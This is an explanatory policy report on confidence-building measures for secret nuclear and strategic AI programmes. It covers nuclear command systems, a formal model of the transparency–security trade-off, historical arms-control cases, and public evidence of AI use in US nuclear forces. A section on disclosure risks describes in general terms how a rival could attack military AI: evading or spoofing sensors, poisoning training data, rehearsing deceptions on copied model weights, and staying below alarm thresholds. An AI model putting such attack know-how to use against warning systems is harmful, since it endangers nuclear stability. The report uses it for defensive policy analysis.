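# Confidence-building and transparency measures for classified nuclear and strategic AI programmes

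## Nuclear AI programmes and confidence-building measures: the basics

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and at least some are bringing artificial intelligence into the systems that would warn of a nuclear attack, help leaders to judge it and carry their orders to the forces. Most of this work is secret, so rivals have to guess what exists, how well it works and how far their opponent relies on it. In a crisis, a wrong guess could be very dangerous. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are voluntary steps, such as notifications, declarations and hotlines, that states take to reduce such misperceptions without limiting each other's weapons. Governments developed CBMs largely for things they could more or less see, such as troop exercises and warships, and these measures are harder to apply to software inside a classified nuclear system.

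### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. Designs vary widely between states. The American one is a useful example because the Pentagon has published an outline of it. It has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

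Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe how the chain starts. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then follow the missile through the middle of its flight. The sensor reports next go through four steps, which appear in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*:

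1. Surveillance: sensors detect an event and report it.
2. Correlation: analysts combine the reports with one another and with intelligence.
3. Warning: operators check what the automated displays show by talking to the sensor sites.
4. Assessment: the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, judges how likely it is that one is in progress.

Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, should confirm an event so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. Officials call this "dual phenomenology".

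The assessment then goes by emergency conference to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the President can authorise nuclear use. If he does, command posts send an emergency action message to the forces over land lines, satellites and relay aircraft. Submerged submarines are hard to reach, because water stops most radio waves, so very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world broadcast to them continuously and one way (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). An intercontinental ballistic missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so a President who wanted to respond before impact would have to complete the whole process in less time than that.

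Engineers design NC3 around what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. An authorised order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without authority. These aims are in tension because an extra check against an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one.

### Where AI could enter

Much of NC3 is classified, so Saltini and colleagues had to infer much from official statements and other open sources. They expect AI to be used mostly in strategic warning and decision support, followed by targeting. Strategic warning means detecting and assessing a possible nuclear attack. AI could merge data from many sensors, distinguish warheads from decoys and filter out false alarms. In decision support, it could assemble a single picture of the situation and recommend courses of action within moments. In targeting, it could continually update strike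 options as intelligence arrives, whereas older planning relied on fixed flight profiles. In communications, it could find a route for an order while an enemy is attacking the links. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, also include maintenance algorithms that learn from past breakdowns to predict future ones.

"AI" refers to very different kinds of program in these accounts. Missile-warning systems already use rule-based programs, in which the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can read the rules. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems of that kind. A deep neural network instead learns patterns from data, and even its designers may struggle to explain a particular result. There have also been few nuclear crises for it to learn from. A government that declared "we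 use AI in early warning" could mean either kind of program, and the two should worry a rival to very different degrees.

The functions are also linked. Warning data feed decision support, which in turn feeds targeting. If a warning program misreads a sensor, the error may reach the President as a confident-looking recommendation. There may still be a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn of automation bias, in which operators may over time come to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically and mistake them for their own judgement.

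It is also hard to say where a nuclear AI programme begins. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. A data-fusion tool that an air force bought for conventional war might later support nuclear warning, even though no one had started a nuclear AI programme.

### Strategic AI and strategic stability

Strategic AI, as used here, is AI outside NC3 that can still affect the nuclear balance. It might sift sensor data to find submarines or mobile missiles, or guide conventional weapons towards a rival's command centres. Su and colleagues describe such concerns in several countries. A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose American missile submarines. In 2018, scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing described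 Chinese and Russian fears that the technology for homing in on mobile launchers would one day threaten the two countries' ability to retaliate.

Both are fears about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategic stability depends heavily on this capability. Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack has reason to fire them early, to plan to launch on warning before incoming warheads land, and to build more. The Livermore report is a small example of the last, because its remedy for vulnerable submarines was a new mobile land-based missile.

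AI could also have the opposite effect. Software that processed warning data faster might give leaders more time to decide, and a government confident in its warning data has less cause to panic. The effects also depend on what states believe about each other's AI. A state that overrates its rival's submarine-hunting software will respond as if the software worked, perhaps by buying missiles or changing its nuclear posture. Confidence-building measures could help when a state overestimates a rival's capability, but honest disclosure could make matters worse when the capability is real.

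### Classification

Governments restrict classified information to people who have the right clearance and need it for their work. In the United States, executive orders govern most secrets, but a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, governs those about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* explains that the government concluded in 1946 that weapons of such destructive power needed a special system. The Act's main category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The US National Academies describe the Energy Department's view that such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has looked at it. Information that mainly concerns the military use of the weapons can move to a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified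 despite its name, if the Energy and Defense Departments both agree. Because the Energy Department's authority over Restricted Data extends across the whole government, the Defense Department cannot always decide alone what to tell Russia or China.

Even the existence of a programme can be secret. The Pentagon places some of its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which may contain their own compartments, sub-compartments and projects. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, describes three levels. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, but may not refer to an unacknowledged one at all. A waived programme is exempt even from the normal notice to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defence committees may hear of it, though U.S. Air Force (2017) policy also allows access to the committees' staff directors. A diplomat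 could therefore deny in good faith something that another part of the same government is building. Outsiders cannot find out whether any nuclear AI programme is unacknowledged or waived.

### Confidence-building measures, arms control and verification

States have tried to reassure one another for centuries, but the term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Its 35 signatories agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let observers watch, all on a voluntary basis. Puscas recounts this history in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and asks what governments might carry over to AI.

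*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was an early and fairly full treatment of confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI. It defines CBMs as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. States can agree on such measures even when they have little common interest. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow both accepted that they might fight, but they preferred that any war start by decision rather than by accident or misunderstanding, and that was enough for them to set up a hotline.

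Arms control goes further than CBMs because states agree to give up developing, fielding or using some weapon, or some feature or application of one. They usually want a way to detect cheating. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a declaration is true or a state is meeting its obligations. It can accompany a CBM as well as a treaty, and European states agreed on verifiable CBMs in Stockholm in 1986. The CNAS report describes a range of options for nuclear AI, from informal statements, such as an American general's remark in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop" on a nuclear bomber, through codes of conduct and joint statements of principle, to a treaty with some means of checking compliance.

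The line between CBMs and arms control is not clear. Puscas counts some constraints on military activity as CBMs, including a 1999 European rule on how often states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops. Because that rule restricts forces, it could equally be classed as arms control. A narrower definition, in which a CBM changes what a rival knows without limiting weapons, is more useful for secret programmes.

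For classified systems, it is more useful to group confidence-building measures (CBMs) by what a government has to disclose. Lists usually group them by diplomatic form, such as information exchanges, notifications, visits and points of contact.

| Disclosure | Example | What the rival learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentions | A public pledge that a person will approve any nuclear launch | What the government says it will do |
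| Events | A message that a system has malfunctioned, or advance notice of a test | That something has happened or soon will, with the sender's explanation |
| Practices | An outline of how a military tests AI before fielding it | How careful the process is on paper, but little about any one system |
| Evidence about a system | A record or measurement that inspectors can compare with a declaration | Something about the system itself |

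A pledge reveals almost no secrets, but it is easy to fake. Evidence about a system is much harder to fake, though it may also help an attacker.

Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to fill in forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas reports that the returns have been sparse and inconsistent, mainly because governments have been unwilling to take part. Some wrong entries have innocent causes, such as haste or poor coordination between agencies. A rival government cannot tell these from deliberate errors, so forms meant to reassure it can raise new doubts.

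Other states can't see a drone's programming from the outside, as the CNAS report points out, but they can watch how the drone behaves and compare that with agreed rules. They have no comparable way to observe a warning algorithm in a command centre. The algorithm's visible effects might appear only in a crisis, when it would be too late to ask questions about it.

States also have no agreed definition of AI. When delegates raised this at a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, the reply was that CBMs for outer space had gone ahead without a definition of a space weapon. That reasoning is adequate for a hotline, but a declaration is of little use to readers who do not know what its terms cover.

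### The setting in 2026

Governments now have fewer nuclear arms control treaties to rely on. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough given China's nuclear build-up. In May the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also ended without consensus on an outcome document, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The centre's researchers still think AI may be one of the more promising nuclear subjects for cooperation, because concern about military AI and AI safety has created diplomatic momentum that traditional arms control has lost.

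## Why disclosure can endanger the state that discloses

Even a government that wants to calm a rival has reasons to keep quiet about its nuclear AI. An inspector who confirms that a warning system works as declared may also learn how to fool it. This is an example of the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also help a rival attack or outcompete the state that provides it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled the trade-off mathematically and tested the model on three arms races. They study arms control rather than AI or CBMs, but they count voluntary reports as a kind of openness alongside inspections, so much of their argument carries over.

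### A model with two states

The two states in the model disagree about something, such as territory, and bargain over it again and again. One of them, the arming state, could build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, wants to know whether it is doing so. Each round goes like this:

1. The monitor either offers a settlement or takes a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
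2. The arming state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it chooses whether to invest secretly in the weapon. The investment costs something and may or may not succeed that round. Both states learn at once of a success.
4. If the investment has not yet succeeded, the monitor still has some chance of detecting it. The chance is higher when the arming state is open.

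Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the monitor never mistakes compliance for cheating, though real inspectors can. They say that a modest rate of false positives would make deals harder to reach but would not qualitatively change the results.

Opening up to inspectors may also let in spies who recruit sources or identify targets. If conflict breaks out, the monitoring state may then do better and the arming state worse.

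Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that the state stays closed only to avoid a disadvantage in conflict, not to hide its arming, since both sides already know that it will arm. If that is right, secrecy on its own is weak evidence that a state has something forbidden to hide.

A deal could spare both sides these costs. The arming state would give up the weapon, and the monitor would offer it a better settlement in return. Suppose first that there are no inspections and the monitor relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Such a deal can hold only if

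δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where:

- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the present worth of a payoff due next round.
- λ is the chance that one round of investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet produced it.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from a deal compared with having none.
- k is the cost of one round of investment.
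- W is what the arming state could expect from conflict once it had the weapon.
- V is what it would get if the monitor caught it and the deal collapsed.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted chance of a better position minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward that a cheating state stands to lose. The state loses it if the weapon appears (probability λ), or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it (probability τ(1−λ)). The monitor cannot promise more than S, because it would then be better off without the deal.

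For illustration, suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1 and W − V = 6. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.47, and the left-hand side is 0.095 + 0.855τ. The deal therefore holds only if τ is at least 0.375 ÷ 0.855, or about 0.44, which means the monitor has to catch nearly half of all attempts in the round in which they happen. If the weapon is more valuable, so that W − V is 8, τ has to be at least about 0.66.

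Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is easiest to meet for things that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons of similar military effect, which a rival can hardly see and can easily mistake for ordinary software.

### When openness gives too much away

If monitoring from outside is inadequate, the arming state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a cheat would gain no head start, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why states sign so few arms control agreements. The obstacle is the militarily useful information that inspectors gain beyond what they need to verify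 compliance.

A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. One is the inequality above, with the higher detection chance that openness brings. (The values of S and V may also change, because the monitor might now punish cheating with a better-informed attack.) The other is

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

M is the monitor's expected payoff from conflict while the arming state is open, and V here is the arming state's payoff if it shuts the inspectors out, invests and fails. The left-hand side adds up what each state could get by leaving the deal. The monitor could use what it has learnt to attack or to build up its own forces, while the arming state could shut the inspectors out and race for the weapon. If these two options are together worth more than the total value to be shared, 1/(1−δ), no settlement can keep both states in the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting limit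 on openness the security requirement.

With δ = 0.95 there are 20 units to share. Suppose that conflict without a deal would be worth 13 to the monitor and 6 to the arming state, leaving the surplus of 1 used above, and that W is 12. The second condition then holds only if M is no more than about 13.5. If inspections improve the monitor's prospects in conflict by more than about half a unit, or 4 per cent, the monitor would rather exploit the inspections than keep its word.

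Suppose that satellites and spies alone give a detection chance of 0.2, and that the deal needs at least 0.44. If each further 0.1 of detection adds 0.1 to M, the monitor reaches the ceiling at a detection chance of about 0.7, so a deal is possible anywhere between 0.44 and about 0.7. If each further 0.1 adds 0.3 to M, the monitor reaches the ceiling at about 0.37, which is below the minimum for a deal. No number of inspections would then both satisfy the monitor and keep the arming state safe, so more negotiation over the number would not help.

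How quickly inspections expose secrets depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Enrichment plants and reactors are big, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going anywhere else. Weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors might have to search many military bases. A country with a free press and civilian-owned sites has less to lose from inspections than one where the army runs everything.

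A confidence-building measure (CBM) sets no limits, so a state cannot cheat on it in the model's sense. The transparency requirement is therefore looser, and the rival need only learn enough from the disclosure to change its mind. The security requirement is as strict as before. A government can always meet it by disclosing almost nothing, which is much of the appeal of a bare pledge, but the rival then learns very little.

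### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of 2003 is the starkest of the three historical tests. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A deal in which Iraq proved this and the United States left it alone would have suited both far better than war. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991, so outside intelligence could not verify a deal without very intrusive inspections. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was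 protected. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed were to this office or the presidential palaces, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and each navy was confident it would hear about a rival's new one without inspections. But conscripts could quickly become soldiers and civil aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections of land and air forces. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that such inspections could work. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop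 believing Britain's promise to defend it.

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached the broadly similar SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles from space. Satellites were not enough to monitor intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile. In talks on these missiles, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections instead. For a Soviet missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

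This last case is the best evidence for the theory, because the weapons and the rivals stayed the same while the plan for inspections changed. However, the Soviet leadership had also changed, so the case does not isolate the effect of inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much the trade-off contributed to the races. They also chose the cases for their variety rather than at random, and their account of Iraq relies heavily on a single study by Gregory Koblentz. Still, the three settings differ so much that the trade-off is unlikely to be peculiar to nuclear weapons or superpowers.

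### What a rival could do with each fact

Nuclear AI has nearly every feature that makes the trade-off severe. It is invisible from outside, it runs at sites full of other secrets, and it can resemble civilian software, a problem from which Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2024) develops a wider theory. Nuclear inspectors have been able to rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent, as Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A sceptical rival would therefore want to see the system itself, or records from inside it.

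Some of the leakage is avoidable. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) distinguishes information that inspectors pick up incidentally from information that proves compliance but is itself dangerous to reveal. Better procedures can protect the incidental information, for instance by using a fixed-resolution camera or an information barrier that shows inspectors only an agreed answer. They cannot help when a state must list its bases to prove that they hold no banned weapon, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets.

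Knowing how people attack AI systems helps in judging which facts about them are dangerous to disclose. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks partly by how much the attacker knows, from "black-box" attackers with limited access to "white-box" attackers with full knowledge. For AI that classifies or predicts, the OECD summary of that scheme lists three main kinds of attack: evasion, which presents inputs that the system misreads; poisoning, which corrupts the data it learns from; and privacy attacks, which extract information that should stay hidden. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI. Outsiders cannot test how far that is true of a real warning system, so what follows is inferred from ordinary AI.

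An attacker gains very little from knowing that a warning system includes some AI. The disclosure might direct spies towards the programme, but a competent intelligence service would be looking anyway. Knowing the AI's function is more useful. If a government declares that AI sorts infrared satellite data, a rival knows which sensor to try to deceive. A declaration that AI schedules the maintenance of radio transmitters would reassure the rival and give it little to exploit.

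A government can usually say that a person must approve an action without helping an attacker, but disclosing the details of that person's role could create a risk. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, warns that AI and large datasets may enable attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security (NTI, 2025). A rival that knew who checks the system's output, where they sit and how many minutes they have could target or mislead them. Operators may also trust a machine too much or too little (European Leadership Network, 2025), and a rival could exploit either habit.

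Test results clearly show the trade-off between credibility and security. A state can safely announce that its missile-warning system passed its tests, but no sceptic would believe the bare statement. A breakdown of errors by weather, sensor, missile type and angle of approach would be far more convincing, but it would also show a rival where the gaps in warning are.

Training data may include records of a rival's missile tests, which show what the state's sensors can pick up and from where. Sharing them would expose the state's intelligence sources. A system may also misjudge an event unlike anything in its training data, and a rival that knew what the data contained could look for such an event. If the rival also learnt where the data came from, it might try to corrupt the next batch. The Atlantic Council lists poisoning training data, spoofing sensors and disabling data links as ways to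 attack military AI.

**Alarm thresholds.** A threshold is the level of evidence at which a system raises the alarm. Missile-warning systems use rule-based programs that send their findings to human operators to validate, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). These programs are safer because they are predictable, but a rival that knew the rules could also predict how they would respond. It might try to keep the first signs of an attack below the threshold, or set off an alarm on purpose. Declared red lines create a similar problem, Karl Mueller writes in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), because an opponent that knows exactly where the line is can safely come right up to it. The requirement for two independent kinds of sensor reduces the risk, because an attacker would have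 to deceive both.

**Model weights.** A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. A rival with a copy could test deceptions on the model in private until one worked. The weights would also do little to reassure the rival. Fujimoto and Benz report that methods for reading a network's reasoning from its internals do not yet give evidence that experts would universally accept. The rival's engineers might therefore find it easier to attack the model than to confirm that it was safe.

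### Capabilities that stop working once revealed

Strategic AI raises a different difficulty, because the fact that a system works may itself be the secret. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities. Such a capability depends on a weakness that the enemy has not noticed, and may become worthless once the enemy fixes it. A new tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy has heard about it, as they explained in an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017).

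The main example in the International Security article is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which Long described in the journal's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s the US Navy could track these submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded fairly easily. John Walker, a spy inside the Navy, then revealed it. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines nearer home, where it could protect them, and the United States needed years to recover some of the advantage it had lost. By the 1980s, American admirals were discussing their submarine-hunting in open testimony to Congress, because they had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines even if Moscow knew exactly what the problem was.

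Green and Long draw two tests from such cases: whether the state has other ways to do the same job, and how easily the rival could counter the capability. A state can reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would be slow to counter, but it should hide a unique one that the rival could easily counter. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other sources, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications. The administration said nothing about CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to jam Soviet command links, because the Soviet Union could probably have closed the gaps it exploited fairly easily.

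The risk of disclosing an AI program that finds submarines or mobile missiles depends on how easily a rival can counter it. If the program detects engine noise, the rival may need to build a new class of submarine. If it has learnt that launchers tend to use certain roads, the rival can switch roads within a week. Machine learning is useful largely because it finds patterns that the rival doesn't know it is making, and many of those may be easy to change. If so, such programs would be among the capabilities that governments hide longest.

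Green and Long write about disclosure meant to deter a rival or shape a competition, whereas a confidence-building measure is meant to reassure. A state that proved it could find its rival's submarines would be honest, but it would also badly frighten the rival. The rival might then adopt launch on warning or diversify its nuclear forces, as Su and colleagues warn.

Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a state can show what a weapon achieves while hiding the technical details. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union see that stealth worked but gave it false information about how. This may be good deterrence, but it is a bad precedent for confidence-building, because a government known to mix truth and deception in its disclosures will find it harder to convince others when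 it is being honest.

For AI in warning or decision support, the seven facts run roughly in this order, from the safest to disclose to the most dangerous:

| Fact | What it could tell a worried rival | What a hostile rival could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Whether there is anything to ask about | Direct spies towards the programme |
| Function | Whether AI affects warning and advice or only support work | Choose which sensor or data link to interfere with |
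| Human role | Whether a person must approve an action | Target or mislead the people, if it learns the details |
| Test results | How reliable the system is | Find the conditions in which warning is weakest |
| Training data | Whether developers prepared the system for unusual events | Learn what the sensors can see, stage something unfamiliar, or corrupt later data |
| Alarm thresholds | How easily a false alarm could arise | Stay below the threshold, or set off an alarm |
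| Model weights | In principle how the model behaves, though experts struggle to read it | Rehearse deceptions on a private copy |

The order of the rows in the table is a judgement, and how much detail a state discloses can matter more than which row the information falls in. A full account of staffing in a command centre could do more harm than a one-line summary of a test. For a secret tracking capability, disclosing that it exists may belong at the bottom of the table, next to disclosing the weights.

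Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to the monitoring of large AI training runs. He notes that a rival can work out a developer's schedule and bottlenecks by combining a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, hiring records and data on power use. The rival can also store today's disclosures and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears such inferences releases less, its rival grows more suspicious and asks for more access, and the request confirms the original fear. He proposes "filterability", which means monitoring that separates the agreed answer from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitor has collected. He says that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

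### Other reasons for secrecy

Governments may stay silent for reasons other than danger from rivals. If a government's main worry is something else, even a cleverly designed inspection will not win it over.

One explanation for secrecy is that ambiguity strengthens a state's position. Holmes gives the example of China's navy, whose modern-looking destroyers bring Beijing political benefits while outsiders cannot tell how well they would fight. A state might similarly benefit if a rival overrated its submarine-hunting software. Saddam's behaviour is a more popular example, but Coe and Vaynman reject the idea that he wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports it and a good deal contradicts it. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for secrecy about early warning. A government wants its rival to believe that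 its warning system works, because a rival that doubted it might be tempted to strike first. A government whose system performed well would therefore gain some advantage by letting its rival know.

If it performed badly, the state would have a weakness to hide, like Britain's bare cupboard. The model already covers such a weakness because a rival, in Britain's case France or Germany, could act on the information. Governments also hide weaknesses from their own people. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, write that the Soviet Union kept its military sites secret in the early Cold War partly because its leaders believed that openness would create doubt at home about the authority of the Soviet system. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which came out of talks among experts from five nuclear powers,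 suggests that a government may deny the risks of nuclear AI to calm the public while it spends heavily on the technology. It also lists as an obstacle that the five governments may not yet know how they would integrate AI into nuclear command. Some of the silence may therefore reflect the lack of a settled plan to disclose.

Suppliers also have secrets to protect. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, and a company whose model ended up in a military system would not want a foreign inspector to have access to its weights. Similar concerns arose in the long talks on a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Daley counts commercial confidentiality among the disputes that contributed to their failure. But commercial secrecy explains only part of the pattern. A company has good reason to protect training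 data and weights, and much less reason to object when a government discloses what a system is for or whether a person approves its recommendations.

The remaining reason for secrecy is habit. Long describes an instinct to conceal, and an essay in War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon for not adapting its processes to a competition in which it should choose what to reveal and what to hide. American law reinforces the habit by treating data about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment they are created. The strongest evidence comes from Coe and Vaynman's account of the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when leaders re-examined their military's objections to missile inspections and concluded that the generals were mostly covering up waste and incompetence. Because inspections would embarrass the generals but barely affect the balance of power, the leaders dropped their opposition. A similar review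 of nuclear AI might find that the upper rows of the table are safer to disclose than officials assume. It may be hard to find anyone to carry out such a review, however. Green and Long observe that very few American officials have access to both the Pentagon's most secret programmes and those of the intelligence agencies, and that those few are usually too senior and too busy to study the question.

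## What is publicly known about AI in nuclear forces

Outside researchers have to rely on speeches, budgets, tenders, company announcements and technical papers to work out what nuclear AI exists. These sources make it fairly clear that AI already helps to design and maintain American nuclear weapons. They contain much less about missile warning and advice to leaders, and most of that is plans and guesses. No government has said that AI helps to carry out its nuclear orders, and there is no good public evidence that it does so anywhere.

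### A ladder of development status

Development status means how far a system has come, from research through testing to operational use, and in which function. Five levels cover the public claims:

1. Research: scientists study a method, or engineers draw up a design, that no military unit has tried.
2. Testing: a prototype runs in trials.
3. Support use: forces or weapons laboratories rely on a program for work such as maintenance, logistics, simulation or training.
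4. Warning or decision support: a program's output reaches the people who judge whether an attack is under way or who advise the leader.
5. Carrying out orders: a program helps to authenticate, route or execute an order to nuclear forces.

A research project on missile warning belongs under research, however alarming its subject. The category of carrying out orders includes a machine that decides to launch, but it would also include a program that only chose the route of an emergency message to a submarine.

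Evidence about AI in nuclear forces varies in strength. A government that describes a particular system it already uses gives fairly firm evidence, even if it has some reason to exaggerate. A contract or tender shows only that somebody wants a system or is paying for one. The weakest evidence is an analyst's reasoning that AI would be useful in some weapon and is therefore probably there.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the usual expert view. It says that AI and machine learning now clearly contribute to many NC3 systems, and that their main role is "assumed" to be in support functions, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. "Assumed" is accurate, because the survey of open sources cited for this claim does not settle the point.

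### The United States

SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman (2026) found in the survey *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the United States publishes by far the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China "a distant second".

Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, has been the most direct about AI in decision support. In the *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025), its commander at the time told senators that it "will use" AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said the command needed data scientists, and that new digital engineering tools could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes this as a sign of growing momentum. But Cotton was describing future use, and the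 gap he hoped to bridge was presumably still open in March 2025. His testimony is firm evidence that the command wanted AI in decision support, but only weak evidence that it already had any.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has talked about modernisation in broader terms. In August, according to Salem (2026) in *STRATCOM*, he described a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort to renew bombers, submarines and land-based missiles together with NC3. At a conference covered in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he named AI among the technologies reshaping the threats America faces. That remark concerns the strategic environment, so it does not move any American system up the ladder.

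"AI in NC3" could refer to AI in any of about 250 systems, from a radio receiver to the conference call on which a President would hear of an attack. Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential for AI in both, but such a list is not evidence of even a research project. Hays notes that many NC3 components use analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. A neural network can hardly run on analogue equipment, which limits how far AI could have spread.

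The strongest evidence comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. In March 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, published a strategy for AI. The agency wants to use machine learning to speed up the design and manufacture of parts, to compare inspection data with simulations when engineers certify a component, and to help monitor warheads in the stockpile. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that it would help to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. It described the nuclear weapons part of this work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. A White House order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science in fields ranging from biotechnology to nuclear fusion.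 The Energy Department says that AI already assists with modelling and simulation for the stockpile, which counts as support use because it concerns the making and upkeep of warheads, not their command.

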